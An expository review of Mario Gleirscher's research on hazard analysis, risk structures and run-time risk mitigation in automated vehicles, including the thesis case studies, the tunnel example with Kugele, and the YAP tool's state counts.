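# Mario Gleirscher's early work on run-time risk mitigation in automated vehicles

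## Hazard analysis and the 2014 thesis: interviews and case studies

Mario Gleirscher is a computer scientist who works on the safety of software-controlled machines. Between about 2011 and 2017, at the Technical University of Munich, he studied how engineers find hazards in these machines, and later how an automated vehicle could do part of this analysis on the road. Throughout this work, he asked how a machine can notice and reduce danger while it operates.

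His first long treatment of the subject is his doctoral thesis, *Behavioural Safety of Technical Systems* (2014), which Manfred Broy supervised and Jan Peleska of the University of Bremen examined as second reader. The thesis concerns machines in general, and in it engineers still reduce the danger during design. His later papers on vehicles use "risk structures" (transition systems that track all the hazards of a driving situation) and a software tool called YAP, and they build on vocabulary that safety engineers have used for decades.

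### Hazards, methods and standards

A mishap is an event that causes harm, injury, damage or loss. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to a mishap. If the parking brake of a loaded truck fails on a slope, the failure is a hazard and the resulting crash is a mishap. Causal factors are all the things that contribute to the crash, such as a worn part or a driver who left the cab too early. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from *unreasonable* risk, so some risk always remains. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawyers and the public often understand safety in a more absolute sense.

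Most of these machines work as a control loop in which sensors measure a physical process, software computes a response, actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Engineers have several standard ways to look for hazards in such a loop.

- Fault tree analysis starts from a failure and reasons backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a fault in one component and reasons forwards to its effects.
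- A hazard and operability study (HazOp) applies guide words such as "too late" or "too much" to each part of a process.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances even if every component works.

Two standards matter most for cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from failures of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). For example, a camera may work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. Nolte and colleagues review the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Gleirscher worked with the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, before there was a SOTIF standard.

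The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the system drives but may require the human to take over. At Level 4, it must drive without human help within set conditions, and at Level 5, in all conditions. A vehicle that cannot finish its trip must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that makes a crash less likely, such as a standstill away from traffic.

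The last item, a labelled transition system, is a mathematical structure made of states joined by arrows, each named after the action that causes the change. For example, a door can be described by the states "open" and "closed" and the actions "push" and "pull". Nearly all of Gleirscher's models are more elaborate versions of this structure.

### Two complaints about practice, and nine interviews

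Gleirscher begins by complaining that engineers lack guidance for building models and that their models are imprecise, especially about how a component fault relates to a safety goal for the whole machine. He argues that standards prescribe a process and focus on reliability, even though a reliable machine can still do something dangerous. He also complains that analysts neglect the machine's environment, including its operators. More automation makes this problem worse, because it leaves the human with the hardest interventions when something has failed.

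The same chapter has a table of accident figures, which Gleirscher uses to show how safety requirements arise from the ways people use machines. He does not tie it to either complaint, but it bears on the second, because technical defects caused few of the road accidents:

| Accidents | Number | Share with technical causes |
|---|---|---|
| German trucks, 2003 | about 38,000 | 6% |
| US motor vehicles, 2005–07 | about 2.2 million | about 3% |
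| German road traffic, 2011, with personal injury | about 306,000 | about 1% |
| German production plants, 2007–10, fatal | 983 | about 15% |

For the trucks, inadequate speed, inattention or fatigue accounted for more than 40 per cent of accidents. The figures come from bodies including a road safety agency and a motoring club, which may count causes differently, but the differences would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that an analysis limited to broken parts misses most road accidents. However, the figures describe vehicles with human drivers. Once software chooses the speed and monitors the road, the automated system has to handle much of what the table attributes to people.

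Gleirscher interviewed nine practitioners, mostly from the car and commercial vehicle industries, between June and August 2012. Three had more than six years of dedicated safety practice. He started from four hypotheses: that demand for safety is rising, that safety work lacks integration across disciplines, that standards are neither harmonised nor mature, and that analysts lack guidance and hardly use shared models. He then sorted the answers by whether they confirmed or refuted these hypotheses.

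There were plenty of confirmations. One expert said that companies split a vehicle into safe subsystems and then neglect the whole. Another interviewee said that ISO 26262 neglects driver error, and a third that the machinery industry's "access and working areas" are easier to understand than the car industry's "driving situations". From the answers Gleirscher drew four findings:

1. Producers bear responsibility for the entire system.
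2. Suppliers struggle to assure their own parts against the producer's requirements.
3. Practice tends to shift responsibility to the human operator, by arguing from reliability to safety.
4. Methods and tools are not a critical problem.

The fourth is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, and the refuting answers explain why. Three interviewees were mostly content with customised spreadsheets and tools. The expert who had complained about neglect of the whole also held that a model of the complete vehicle is neither necessary nor possible. Gleirscher deserves credit for printing these answers, but his questions tended to invite criticism. Asking "Which deficiencies do you perceive in your methods and tools?" presupposes that there are some. Nine interviews conducted this way can establish that certain problems occur in real companies and what they look like from inside, but not how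 common they are or whether a new modelling method would solve them.

### Behavioural safety, worked through on a cash machine

Gleirscher proposes examining what a machine is specified to do, and what people and things around it may do, before anyone designs the parts. The analyst writes a *world model*, which combines a transition system for the machine with one for its environment. The states are grouped into modes of operation. Each action has a condition for when it may happen, a trigger for when it must, a delay, a priority, a probability and an effect. A list of safety goals accompanies the model.

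Chapter 4 defines behavioural safety as the degree of freedom from known hazards, and gives it a number:

*behavioural safety = (largest number of safety goals that the world model satisfies together) ÷ (number of safety goals on the list)*

If there are four goals and the model satisfies three of them together, the value is 0.75. The analyst may stop when it reaches 1. The value is better read as a stopping rule than as a measure of danger, because a pinched finger and a fatal crash count the same, and a hazard that nobody has thought of does not count at all. It also depends on how many goals the analyst writes down, so an analyst with one goal will reach 1 well before an analyst with forty.

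The pilot case is a cash machine, a system small enough to follow by hand through the method's three stages. The first stage is to understand the system. Gleirscher derives a model from two use cases, withdrawing and depositing cash. The model includes a lid over the cash slot, with the modes closed, opening, open and closing, and a customer whose hands may be in the slot, at the panel or elsewhere. He then adds defects, in this case a lid that opens and closes at random.

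In the second stage, the analyst identifies hazards by working backwards from harm. Guide words such as "clamp", "burn" and "collide" help the analyst list mishaps. For example, "clamp" suggests squeezed hands, a mishap in which a hand is in the slot while the lid is not fully open. The analyst then searches the sequences of events that lead to this state and finds a hazard called unexpected closure. This hazard is present when, within the last 20 time steps, a hand has entered the slot and the lid has switched from opening to closing.

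To count as a hazard, a condition must raise the probability of a later mishap above a threshold, which is 1 per cent for the cash machine. Gleirscher writes this as EF(χ → P>Pr[XFφ]), where χ is the hazard, φ the mishap and Pr the threshold. He explains it as requiring a reachable state where χ holds and the mishap is likely enough to follow, but that needs an "and" in place of the arrow. As printed, the formula is also true if the model can reach any state where χ does not hold. Nearly every model can, so a tool that applied the formula literally would accept almost anything as a hazard. The difference did not affect the cases, because he wrote the checks out by hand and reported no results from a model checker (a program that explores all the states of a model).

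In the third stage, the analyst improves the machine's functionality by turning each hazard into a safety goal and each goal into a measure. An *avoidance* goal requires that the hazard never occur. A *mitigation* goal allows the hazard, provided that the mishap never follows and the machine keeps returning to safety. An *alleviation* goal limits how long the danger or harm lasts. Each goal holds with a stated probability because certainty is not possible.

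Gleirscher first set a 99 per cent mitigation goal for the squeezed-hands hazard and split it into an assumption about the customer and a guarantee about the machine. He assumed that customers keep their hands in the slot for less than five seconds. The guarantee was that the lid presses with less than 70 newtons when a hand is in the way, and stays open if its sensors detect an obstacle. Since customers will break the five-second limit, he also considered a weaker assumption, that they can pull their hands back in time, and an alternative goal that puts no duty on the customer.

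This record of duties may be the most useful part of the thesis for anyone interested in automated driving. Every safety argument for a vehicle depends on an assumption about what the person in the seat will do, and here the analyst has to write that assumption down, so colleagues can challenge it.

### The truck

The main case study is a commercial road vehicle. Gleirscher drew his knowledge of it from research projects with ITK Engineering and BMW, then simplified heavily. In the model, the truck moves forwards or backwards along a straight line of 100 positions, at one of a few speeds. The three use cases are using the truck, parking it on a steep hill, and braking. The analysis concentrates on driving, the stop brake (which holds the truck at a standstill) and the airbag.

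In this model, a collision means being less than 2 units from another object at a relative speed of more than 1. Gleirscher worked back from this and three other mishaps to the following hazards. The classes rank how reliable the countermeasure must be, and he suggests that "high" might correspond to ASIL D, the strictest class in ISO 26262.

| Hazard | Mishap | Driving situation | Class | Measure |
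|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drives away unattended | Collision | Parked on a steep hill, fully loaded, stop brake on | High | Backup braking |
| Airbag release has distracted the driver | Collision | Driving | High | Prevent the unexpected release |
| Airbag expands without a crash | Distraction | Driving | High | Shut the airbag down, light a warning lamp, repair |
| Airbag fails to expand in a crash | Passenger hits the interior | Driving | High | Maintenance and repair |
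| Airbag expands correctly but does harm | Driver or co-driver hit | Driving with a bottle or child seat in the release area | Medium | Instruct drivers |

The unattended driveaway is the most concrete example of the method. In the model, the stop brake under a heavy load has a 90 per cent chance of working at each step, a 5 per cent chance of braking unstably and a 5 per cent chance of not braking. If it does not brake, the truck starts to roll. The stop brake is then switched on while the speed is not zero, which enables a new action, "detect defective brake". When several actions are possible, the one with the smallest priority number happens first. Normal braking has priority 3, the defective variants 1.5 and the new action 1, so detection happens first. The truck then enters a backup mode, in which a second braking function slows it until somebody repairs the fault.

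Gleirscher calls this arrangement fail-operational because the machine continues in a reduced but safe mode after a fault. The airbag is fail-silent, which means that it switches itself off and lights the lamp when its diagnosis finds a defect. Both are early versions of a machine that detects and reduces danger while operating, although an engineer has worked out every step beforehand.

The brake's avoidance goal is that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the truck never drives away unattended. But the hazard is detected only when the speed is no longer zero, after the truck has begun to roll. Whether the measure meets the goal depends on how often the brake fails and how the analyst counts the first moment of movement. Gleirscher left that calculation to future tools. He also says that no technical measure yet compensates for an airbag whose release the system suppresses or cancels.

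Gleirscher admits that the variables leave out gravity, road gradient, ice and wind, so the "steep hill" consists only of a full load and an active stop brake. This is a large omission, because his second complaint in the thesis is that analysts neglect the environment, and it limits what we can learn from the case about real trucks. He also skipped the reliability analysis that would have justified the defect probabilities, because he preferred a simple case to a precise defect model.

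### What the author concluded, and the papers around the thesis

In chapter 7, Gleirscher judges that the two cases show "to a sufficient extent" that the method supports its purpose of checking a specification for safety before anyone builds the machine. He did not run a controlled experiment, and he leaves open whether the method fits practical needs and whether its effort exceeds its benefits.

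A company would ask these questions first, but a case study run by the method's inventor cannot answer them. He knew which hazards the method was good at expressing, chose the functions to model, and decided when the search was finished. No second team analysed the same truck with FMEA or STPA to see who found more hazards. The cases do show that a person can follow the procedure from use cases through to safety measures, and that the notation can express both a crushed hand and a failed brake. They are also detailed enough for outsiders to criticise, which is useful in a field where much of the analysis stays inside companies.

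Most of the limits Gleirscher lists concern the model, which hides the machine's inner workings, uses equal time steps, and may be wrong. He worries most about the model being wrong. If the specification and the finished machine contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. A correct machine may also look faulty when compared with a faulty model.

This problem had occupied him since *Hazard-based selection of test cases* (2011), one of the preliminary studies for the thesis. The paper uses hazards to guide testing. A model checker generates sequences of events that lead towards a hazard, and engineers run them as tests on the real system. This method depends on the model in the same way. If the model lacks the relevant variable, the method may never generate the test that would expose the defect.

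*Hazard Analysis for Technical Systems* (2013) was Gleirscher's first publication specifically on hazard analysis, and it supplied some of the material for the truck case study. In the same year he worked with Sonila Dobi, Maria Spichkova and Peter Struss on tracing the effects of component faults through a vehicle's retarder, an auxiliary brake. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) is part of the same line of work.

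By 2017 he had turned to how engineers use the results of hazard analysis. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* gives a modular pattern for basing such an argument on a hazard analysis. The bibliography *Mario Gleirscher* lists it in the proceedings of a 2017 IEEE symposium on high-assurance systems, along with his paper *Defining Risk States in Autonomous Road Vehicles*.

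## Formal definitions: risk structures and the safest possible state

In the thesis, an engineer worked out the truck's response to a failed brake long before anyone drove the truck. An automated car will meet combinations of faults and traffic that nobody has planned for, so it needs a way to choose a target state while driving. Gleirscher worked on this problem with Stefan Kugele, a colleague in Munich.

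In *Reaching Safe States in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, a conference abstract of September 2016, Gleirscher and Kugele outlined what engineers must consider when they define safe states for a passenger car and plan how to reach them. *Defining Risk States in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, a four-page paper, followed four months later. It explains how to get from sensor readings to statements about driving and introduces an early version of the tunnel example below.

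Gleirscher and Kugele (2017) then presented the full theory at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*. Their single safety goal is that the vehicle can always reach a *safest possible state*, given the hazards that engineers have identified and that are present in the current driving situation. The paper contains definitions, an algorithm and one worked example but no experiment, so its case depends on whether the definitions capture what we want from a safe car.

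### Three descriptions of the same moment

The theory describes the vehicle at three levels of detail. The lowest level holds sensor values. Software samples continuous signals and rounds them into variables such as the car's speed and location, the street map, and the driver's position in the seat. Each variable belongs to one of three domains: the driver, the vehicle or the road environment. Danger can start in any of these domains, and each can also help to reduce it. If an obstacle appears, an emergency braking assistant may stop the car, the driver may steer around the obstacle, or a digital road sign may have sent a warning.

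The middle level turns these values into predicates, statements that are either true or false. For example, *exitTunnel* is true when the planned route lies within the tunnels and exits on the map. Engineers use predicates to define a driving situation. They choose a condition that stays true throughout it and the risk states in which the vehicle may start.

At the top level, a risk state records which hazards are present and how far the vehicle has dealt with each of them. Leaving out speeds and distances keeps planning manageable, but it also means that a planner can select "hand over to the driver" without information about the distance to the next crossing. Gleirscher and Kugele leave such details to low-level controllers. They assume that the software samples its signals often enough and that the planner is fast enough to be useful, and they accept that a regulator would want to know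 how to verify the abstraction.

### Phases and the mitigation order

Each hazard has its own phase model. The hazard is *inactive* until an endangerment makes it *active*. The vehicle may then mitigate it in one of several ways, each with its own *mitigated* phase. A repair can return a mitigated hazard to inactive. If the active hazard contributes to harm instead, it enters its *mishap* phase, which it cannot leave. A hazard with three possible mitigations therefore has six phases: inactive, active, mishap and the three mitigated ones.

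A risk state is a tuple, or ordered list, with one phase for each hazard. With two hazards A and L, the state (active, inactive) means that A is present and L is not. The *risk state space* is the set of all such tuples. If every hazard has six phases, two hazards give 36 states and ten give about 60 million. The vehicle could never reach most of these, so the construction described below discards many of them.

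Gleirscher and Kugele then define a *mitigation order*, which ranks some states above others. For a single hazard, the order is:

*mishap ≺ active ≺ mitigated ≺ inactive*

Phases further to the right are better. Two different mitigated phases of the same hazard are not ranked against each other. A state σ′ ranks above a state σ only if at least one hazard is in a better phase in σ′ and none is in a worse one. An action is a mitigation if it moves the vehicle to a better state and an endangerment if it moves the vehicle to a worse one.

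This rule is cautious because it never weighs one hazard against another, but it leaves many pairs of states unranked. Suppose a car with a faulty sensor stops in a tunnel. The stop deals with the fault but puts a stationary car in the path of the traffic behind. If the engineer has listed both hazards, one has improved and the other has got worse, so the stop is neither a mitigation nor an endangerment. Automated cars will often face this kind of choice. Gleirscher and Kugele suggest "higher-order mitigations" for the side effects of earlier mitigations, and point out that someone must first identify those side effects as hazards.

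### Weights and risk priority

A risk structure is the weighted labelled transition system that these states and actions form. Each endangerment is weighted with its probability, and each mishap with its severity (marginal, critical or fatal). The weights for a mitigation are its probability of success and the time, energy or other resources it requires.

From these weights, an engineer can calculate the *risk priority* of a state σ:

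*rp(σ) = Pr(σ eventually leads to a mishap in mis′) · (lowest severity among the mishaps in mis′ that are reachable from σ)*

Here mis′ is the set of mishaps the engineer chooses to consider. Severity is a grade, so the dot stands for a special operator that combines a probability with a grade and returns a grade.

The formula resembles the usual definition of risk, except that it takes the *lowest* severity. If a state can lead to either a scraped mirror or a fatal collision, the formula uses the grade of the scraped mirror. Gleirscher and Kugele acknowledge this by calling the result a "minimum partial risk priority". An engineer can avoid the problem by putting only fatal mishaps in mis′, but has to remember to do so. The probability also depends on the controller's strategy, which the formula does not specify.

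### The formula for the safest possible state

Let reach_M(σ) be the set of states that the vehicle can reach from σ without any further endangerment, including σ itself. Then σ′ is a safest possible state from σ if:

*∄ σ″ ∈ reach_M(σ): σ′ ≺ σ″*

No state the vehicle can reach is better than σ′. The controller then has to find the shortest plan from σ to σ′ and carry it out completely.

As printed, the formula doesn't require σ′ itself to be reachable. The state in which every hazard is inactive always satisfies it, because no state ranks higher, even if the car cannot get there without workshop repairs. The requirement to carry out a plan shows that Gleirscher and Kugele meant σ′ to be reachable, so the formula should also require σ′ to belong to reach_M(σ). The rest of this section uses the corrected definition.

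Leaving out further endangerments is a larger assumption. The definition identifies the best state the car can reach if nothing else goes wrong on the way, but a second fault may well occur during the manoeuvre. The planner can then search again from the new state, which is why Gleirscher and Kugele want it to search continuously.

### Building the structure

Engineers build a risk structure for one driving situation at a time. The algorithm starts from the design of the control loop, and a separate procedure such as FMEA or fault tree analysis supplies the hazards. The algorithm then works in rounds:

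1. **Add endangerments.** For each state that is not a mishap, the algorithm proposes new states in which further hazards, alone or in combination, become active or lead to a mishap. If a step is technically possible, the algorithm keeps it and records its probability, along with the severity of any mishap.
2. **Add mitigations.** The algorithm proposes states in which the vehicle has mitigated one or more hazards. Again it keeps the possible steps, and records their probability of success and their cost.
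3. **Prune.** It deletes states that the vehicle cannot reach from the start, and merges states that are equivalent for planning.
4. **Repeat** until it has checked every hazard in every remaining state.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a step is technically possible and in estimating the weights. Gleirscher and Kugele leave both tasks to *oracles*, functions that return an answer by unspecified means. When engineers run the algorithm at their desks, the oracle is their own judgement, so Gleirscher and Kugele want to make these steps interactive. The engineers could have to answer many questions, since ten hazards have 1,023 possible combinations and the algorithm may try many of them in each state.

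They also hope that a vehicle will one day run the algorithm on the road and generate a structure for whatever situation it meets. No engineer would be available to consult then. They call for rules to simplify the state space in this case, but propose no replacement for the engineer's judgement.

A risk structure is "complete" only relative to the hazards that somebody supplied. If nobody thought of smoke in the tunnel, a complete structure contains no state for smoke. The safety measure in the thesis had the same weakness, but here the omission would lead the car to drive on as if the tunnel were clear. Gleirscher and Kugele acknowledge that the meaning of "safest possible" depends on how accurate the sensor variables are, how complete the list of hazards is, and how thoroughly the structure covers the situation.

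### Leaving the tunnel

In the worked example, a car takes an exit inside a tunnel at between 30 and 90 km/h, with a crossing ahead. The autopilot is on and the driver is properly seated. If the autopilot fails, the car's older driver assistance functions (adaptive cruise control and lane keeping) can take over in a reduced form.

The first hazard, A, is a fault in one of the autopilot's sensors. The algorithm adds the state in which A is active, then three ways to mitigate it:

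| State | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing yet | The autopilot has a faulty sensor |
| A1 | Degrades from autopilot to driver assistance | Driver assistance keeps the car going |
| A2 | Switches off the reduced cruise control and brings in the driver | The driver has control, with some assistance still active |
| A3 | Switches off the autopilot and brings in the driver | The driver has control and the autopilot is out of use |

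A1 is a fail-operational response and A3 a fail-silent one, much like the truck's backup brake and its airbag in the thesis.

The next round adds L, a software fault in the reduced lane keeping function. L matters most in A1, where the car depends on that function. If A and L together lead to a mishap, it is a high-speed collision graded "fatal". To mitigate L, the driver assistance can switch itself off and warn the driver, or the car can shut everything down and hand over at once.

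Gleirscher and Kugele give A a probability of .01, L a probability of .02, and the handover that leads to A3 a .50 chance of success at a cost of 3. They introduce each number with "e.g." and attach no time period to the probabilities. The numbers are illustrative, not evidence that autopilot sensors fail on one tunnel exit in a hundred or that half of all handovers fail. The set reach_M contains every state that a permitted arrow leads to, however unreliable the arrow, so a handover that works half the time makes A3 as "reachable" as one that always works.

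According to Gleirscher and Kugele, A2 is a safest possible state from A. By their definition, so is A1, because A1 and A2 are different mitigated phases of one hazard and the mitigation order does not rank them. But a fault in lane keeping can still lead from A1 to a fatal collision. Gleirscher and Kugele reason that driver assistance can no longer cause that collision once the driver has control, so they give both A2 and A3 a risk priority of "marginal". The order alone cannot justify choosing the handover, so the choice has to rest on the weights.

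The planner they sketch does use the weights to search for the lowest-risk mitigation paths. Read literally, their rule for merging equivalent states would merge A1 with A2 and A3, but they merge only A2 and A3. Two years later, in the slides *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) distinguished mitigation orders that can compare all the phases involved from those that can compare only some, and gave each hazard a severity interval.

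The third hazard, R, is a slower driver reaction. It becomes active when the driver looks to the side and takes both hands off the wheel. R is a good choice because A2 and A3 look safe only if the driver is ready to drive. Gleirscher and Kugele list eight new states in which R is active, some of them together with A, L or both. They also add a response to L in which the car warns the driver while coming to a normal stop, which is close to SAE's minimal risk condition.

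However, none of the eight states covers the case that matters most for choosing between A1 and the handover, in which the driver takes over after the sensor fault and then reacts slowly. The published structure for this round is an excerpt that concentrates on endangerments, so the state may be missing only because the example is unfinished. Until someone adds it and estimates its weights, the example gives no good reason to prefer a distracted human to a working lane keeping system.

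### A goal that every vehicle meets

The safety goal requires that the vehicle can always reach a safest possible state. In a finite risk structure, the vehicle always meets this goal, because its current state counts as reachable, and any nonempty finite set of states includes at least one with no better state in the set. For example, if a car's brakes fail at high speed and it has no mitigations, it cannot reach a better state. "Brakes failed" is then its safest possible state, so the car meets the goal.

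So meeting the formal goal does not by itself make risk acceptable. Car standards usually set a threshold of unreasonable risk instead, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. German regulation also allows for cases where the best available state may not be good enough. Nolte and colleagues cite a rule that an automated vehicle must leave public traffic immediately if its "risk minimal state" leads to hazards. They find the wording misleading, but the problem is real, since a car can stop in the best place available and still block a tunnel.

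Gleirscher and Kugele propose a further property for future work, *mitigation monotonicity*. A strategy has this property if risk priority never rises from one step to the next on any of its paths. This would exclude plans that increase risk on the way to safety, which could include sensible ones, because a car may have to cross a busy lane to reach the hard shoulder. They expect to relax the definition for practical use, for example by tolerating some difference in risk priority between steps. Even the strict version sets no upper limit on risk priority, so a plan that starts at "fatal" and stays there satisfies it.

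The theory needs an upper limit on risk, and Gleirscher added one later that year. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, defines a safe state as one whose risk is below a budget *b*. Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock (2021), in *RiskStructures*, similarly want a machine to keep the expected risk of its own actions within an acceptable level. With a limit, a car can fail the test, as the car without brakes does. Somebody still has to choose the limit and estimate the risk well enough to compare the two.

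Gleirscher and Kugele planned to evaluate their results in the car industry, partly to check whether engineers can make fail-operational extensions of existing in-vehicle networks acceptably safe. They thought that for a regulator they would also need a large example with several driving situations, and evidence that the limits of real controllers still allow safe and stable control.

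## Exploring a driving model by computer: the September 2017 paper

Gleirscher and Kugele had worked through their tunnel example by hand, adding one hazard at a time. A few months later, Gleirscher published a larger model of driving in the *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science* and used a program to explore it. The September 2017 paper has the subtitle *A Model for Studying Preparatory Steps*. The steps are three tasks for a safety engineer who has not yet built a controller:

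- Task S is to study the situations that make up driving.
- Task E is to study the endangerments, including the causal factors behind them and the mishaps that may follow.
- Task M is to study the mitigations and prepare countermeasures.

In this paper, Gleirscher replaces his earlier term "hazard" with "causal factor". The new term is broader, so it can cover both low fuel and a crash.

### Two claims about good driving

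Gleirscher starts from Claim 1, that a rational driver always tries to reach and maintain a safe state with respect to every danger the driver can recognise and react to. He accepts that readers may disagree, and there are grounds for doing so in his own thesis, where speed, inattention and fatigue accounted for many of the truck accidents. The claim therefore works better as a standard for how drivers should behave than as a description of how they do.

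Claim 2 applies the standard to a machine. An optimal controller always tries to reach and maintain a state whose risk is within a budget *b*. The claim covers only dangers that the controller can recognise and act on, in situations that are known and recognisable, so a car that cannot detect black ice can skid off the road and still satisfy it.

A more immediate problem is that nobody can use the model to check whether a state is within budget. The paper defines risk as the likelihood of reaching a chosen set of dangerous states, but leaves all probabilities out of the model.

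Neither claim requires the car to avoid every causal factor. Gleirscher describes an inner boundary, which the car crosses whenever a factor becomes active, and an outer boundary, which it crosses when an accident happens. The controller may let the car cross the inner boundary but should make crossing the outer one unlikely.

### Building a trip out of situations

For Task S, Gleirscher borrows from process algebra, a notation for describing systems as combinations of smaller processes. If S and T are stretches of driving, an engineer can combine them in four ways:

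- S ; T means S and then T.
- S | T means either S or T.
- S ∥ T means S and T at the same time.
- S* means S repeated any number of times, including none.

(The printed definition of repetition starts from an empty set of trips, where it needs a set containing one empty trip. Read literally, it would rule out every repeated situation.)

In the example, the car leaves a parking lot, either automatically or with a human driving, and continues at Level 4 or Level 1. From Level 4 it may go through a crossing, exit a tunnel, overtake, halt or steer through a traffic jam. A situation called "supply power" runs in parallel with the whole trip, because a car can run out of fuel anywhere. Another, called "drive", runs in parallel with everything above low speed. The engineer can attach bad weather and obstacles to "drive" once rather than repeating them for each manoeuvre.

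A mitigation can also move the car from one situation to another. For example, if fuel runs low while the car is overtaking, an emergency stop takes it into the "halt" situation, or possibly into a low-speed situation that nobody has modelled yet. The controller then has to continue from the matching risk state in the new situation.

### Causes, countermeasures and constraints

For Task E, the paper sorts endangerments by where they start:

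| Source | Where it starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Technical parts of the controller | The autopilot stops working |
| Disturbance | The driving process | An obstacle appears in the car's path |
| Misuse | Anyone with access to the controls | A human drives carelessly |
| Near-mishap | A mishap for which engineers can prepare a countermeasure | A collision in a car with an airbag |

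The near-mishap category is unusual because it depends on the car's equipment. Gleirscher treats a collision as a near-mishap because he assumes that an airbag will reduce the harm. That assumption may be reasonable for the people inside the car, but it doesn't account for pedestrians, who have no airbag.

For Task M, he distinguishes five classes of mitigation. *Fail-safe* mitigations respond to the vehicle's own failures with fail-silent or fail-operational behaviour. *De-escalation* counters disturbances, for example by stabilising the car. *Protection* prevents risk or reduces harm whether or not anything has failed. *Uncontrolled* mitigations are outside the vehicle's control. *Repair and maintenance* can remove a factor completely, though not necessarily while the vehicle is on the road.

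The engineer then adds constraints on how one causal factor affects another:

- A *requires* B: A can become active only if B has already become active.
- A *causes* B: when A becomes active, B does too.
- A *denies* B: when A becomes active, it prevents B from becoming active.
- A *excludes* B: A makes B irrelevant and deactivates it.

These relationships can depend on the situation. In the model, careless driving causes near-collisions when a human operates the vehicle, but not at Level 4. The constraints come from expert knowledge and from control engineers' experiments. Gleirscher suggests that FMEA could confirm a "causes" constraint and fault tree analysis a "requires" constraint.

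Two further rules, which he calls shaping directives, concern recovery. *Direct* means the car can remove a factor completely while driving. *OffRepair* means the factor can become inactive again only after somebody takes the car out of service.

The paper also translates the constraints into temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. "A excludes B" becomes:

*□[A → ◇≤t (0ᴮ U ¬A)]*

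In words, whenever A is active, B becomes inactive (0ᴮ) within time *t* and stays inactive until A ends. But the operator U ("until") also requires A to end eventually. If A is a collision, a permanently wrecked car violates the formula. The weaker form of "until", which Gleirscher uses for "requires", would avoid this.

### A near-collision worked by hand

Three factors are enough to show how the constraints work: an obstacle in the car's path (O), a near-collision (nC) and a collision (C). If each is simply on or off, there are eight combinations. Gleirscher applies three constraints to them: nC requires O, C requires nC, and C excludes nC. Starting with everything off, endangerments can now produce only the following sequence:

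| Event | Active factors |
|---|---|
| Start | None |
| An obstacle appears | O |
| The car comes too close to it | O and nC |
| The car hits it | O and C |

The constraints therefore leave four of the eight combinations. A near-collision (nC) cannot occur alone because it needs an obstacle, and a collision (C) cannot occur alone because it needs a near-collision first. The constraints also rule out the two combinations with both nC and C, because the collision switches the near-collision off.

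Mitigations add states and arrows. Gleirscher makes nC "direct", so if the car brakes in time, it returns from "O and nC" to "O". The airbag changes C from active to mitigated, which adds a fifth state. C is "offRepair", so the car cannot return to the start on its own, and the controller has to consider an emergency stop or limping home.

The example also shows that a mistaken "requires" constraint shrinks the model by removing a real danger from it. Because nC requires O, the model has no state for a car that is hit from behind by another vehicle when there is no obstacle in its own path. Gleirscher acknowledges the omission and suggests adding another causal factor.

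### What YAP counted

The full example has ten causal factors, which Gleirscher found with a light analysis similar to HazOp. They include low fuel, loss of primary electric power, a weak or dead battery, bad weather and loss of the autopilot. To combine them, he wrote YAP, then short for "yet another planner", and put a preliminary version online with a manual and the example. He later used the tool to design a safety controller for a factory robot (*YAP*, Gleirscher 2020).

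Each factor here has four phases, only one of them mitigated, so ten factors have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of phases. Starting from ordinary Level 4 driving with every factor inactive, YAP found 7,128 reachable states and 51,984 transitions between them. When it counted only the ways the car gets directly into danger, 112 states and 372 transitions remained.

Gleirscher also ran YAP through two random trips, each cut off after five steps. At each step, YAP jumped to a risk state in the new situation and counted the states that were reachable from it. Some of the results were:

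| Trip and step | Situation | Factors considered | Active at the start | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, step 2 | Leaving a parking lot | 3 | Battery | 9 | 17 |
| 1, step 4 | Level 4 driving | 10 | Fuel, primary power, battery, weather, collision | 1,323 | 5,726 |
| 1, step 5 | Traffic jam | 3 | Primary power | 9 | 15 |
| 2, step 1 | Traffic jam | 3 | Battery | 14 | 23 |
| 2, step 2 | Level 4 driving | 10 | Primary power, battery, obstacle, weather, autopilot | 2,190 | 8,432 |
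| 2, step 5 | Overtaking manually | 10 | Primary power, obstacle | 756 | 2,953 |

The largest count on either trip was for exiting a tunnel, with 3,606 states and 15,337 transitions.

A few thousand states are easy for a computer to handle but far too many for an engineer to inspect one by one, so even ten factors require a tool. Gleirscher notes that YAP makes less use of partial-order reduction than comparable fault tree tools do. This technique saves work when several orders of events lead to the same result, so YAP may have room to improve.

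Gleirscher presents the trips as a plausibility check, and they are also useful as one because they can show an engineer what to fix in the model. On the first trip, the car has a collision on record at step 4, but at step 5 it is steering through a traffic jam with only a power fault. The collision should not have disappeared, because a collision is supposed to need repair off the road. The model of the traffic jam considers only three factors, evidently the three power supply faults, because it attaches obstacles and collisions to "drive", which low-speed driving does not include. As a result, a car in a traffic jam cannot hit anything in this model.

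The counts follow from one researcher's list of factors and constraints and include no traffic measurements, so they are not evidence about real roads. Without probabilities, the model also treats common and extremely rare events alike. Gleirscher planned to interpret the driving process as a Markov decision process, in which a controller chooses actions whose outcomes depend on chance.

The counts also do not prove that the car has an effective mitigation strategy in every state. Gleirscher says engineers might want to verify this property but leaves the question open. If "effective" meant returning to the state with no active factors while on the road, the property would not hold, because a collision needs off-road repair. A useful proof would need a weaker goal, such as staying within the risk budget, which would require the missing probabilities.

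### Monitors that enforce rules, and monitors that check the model

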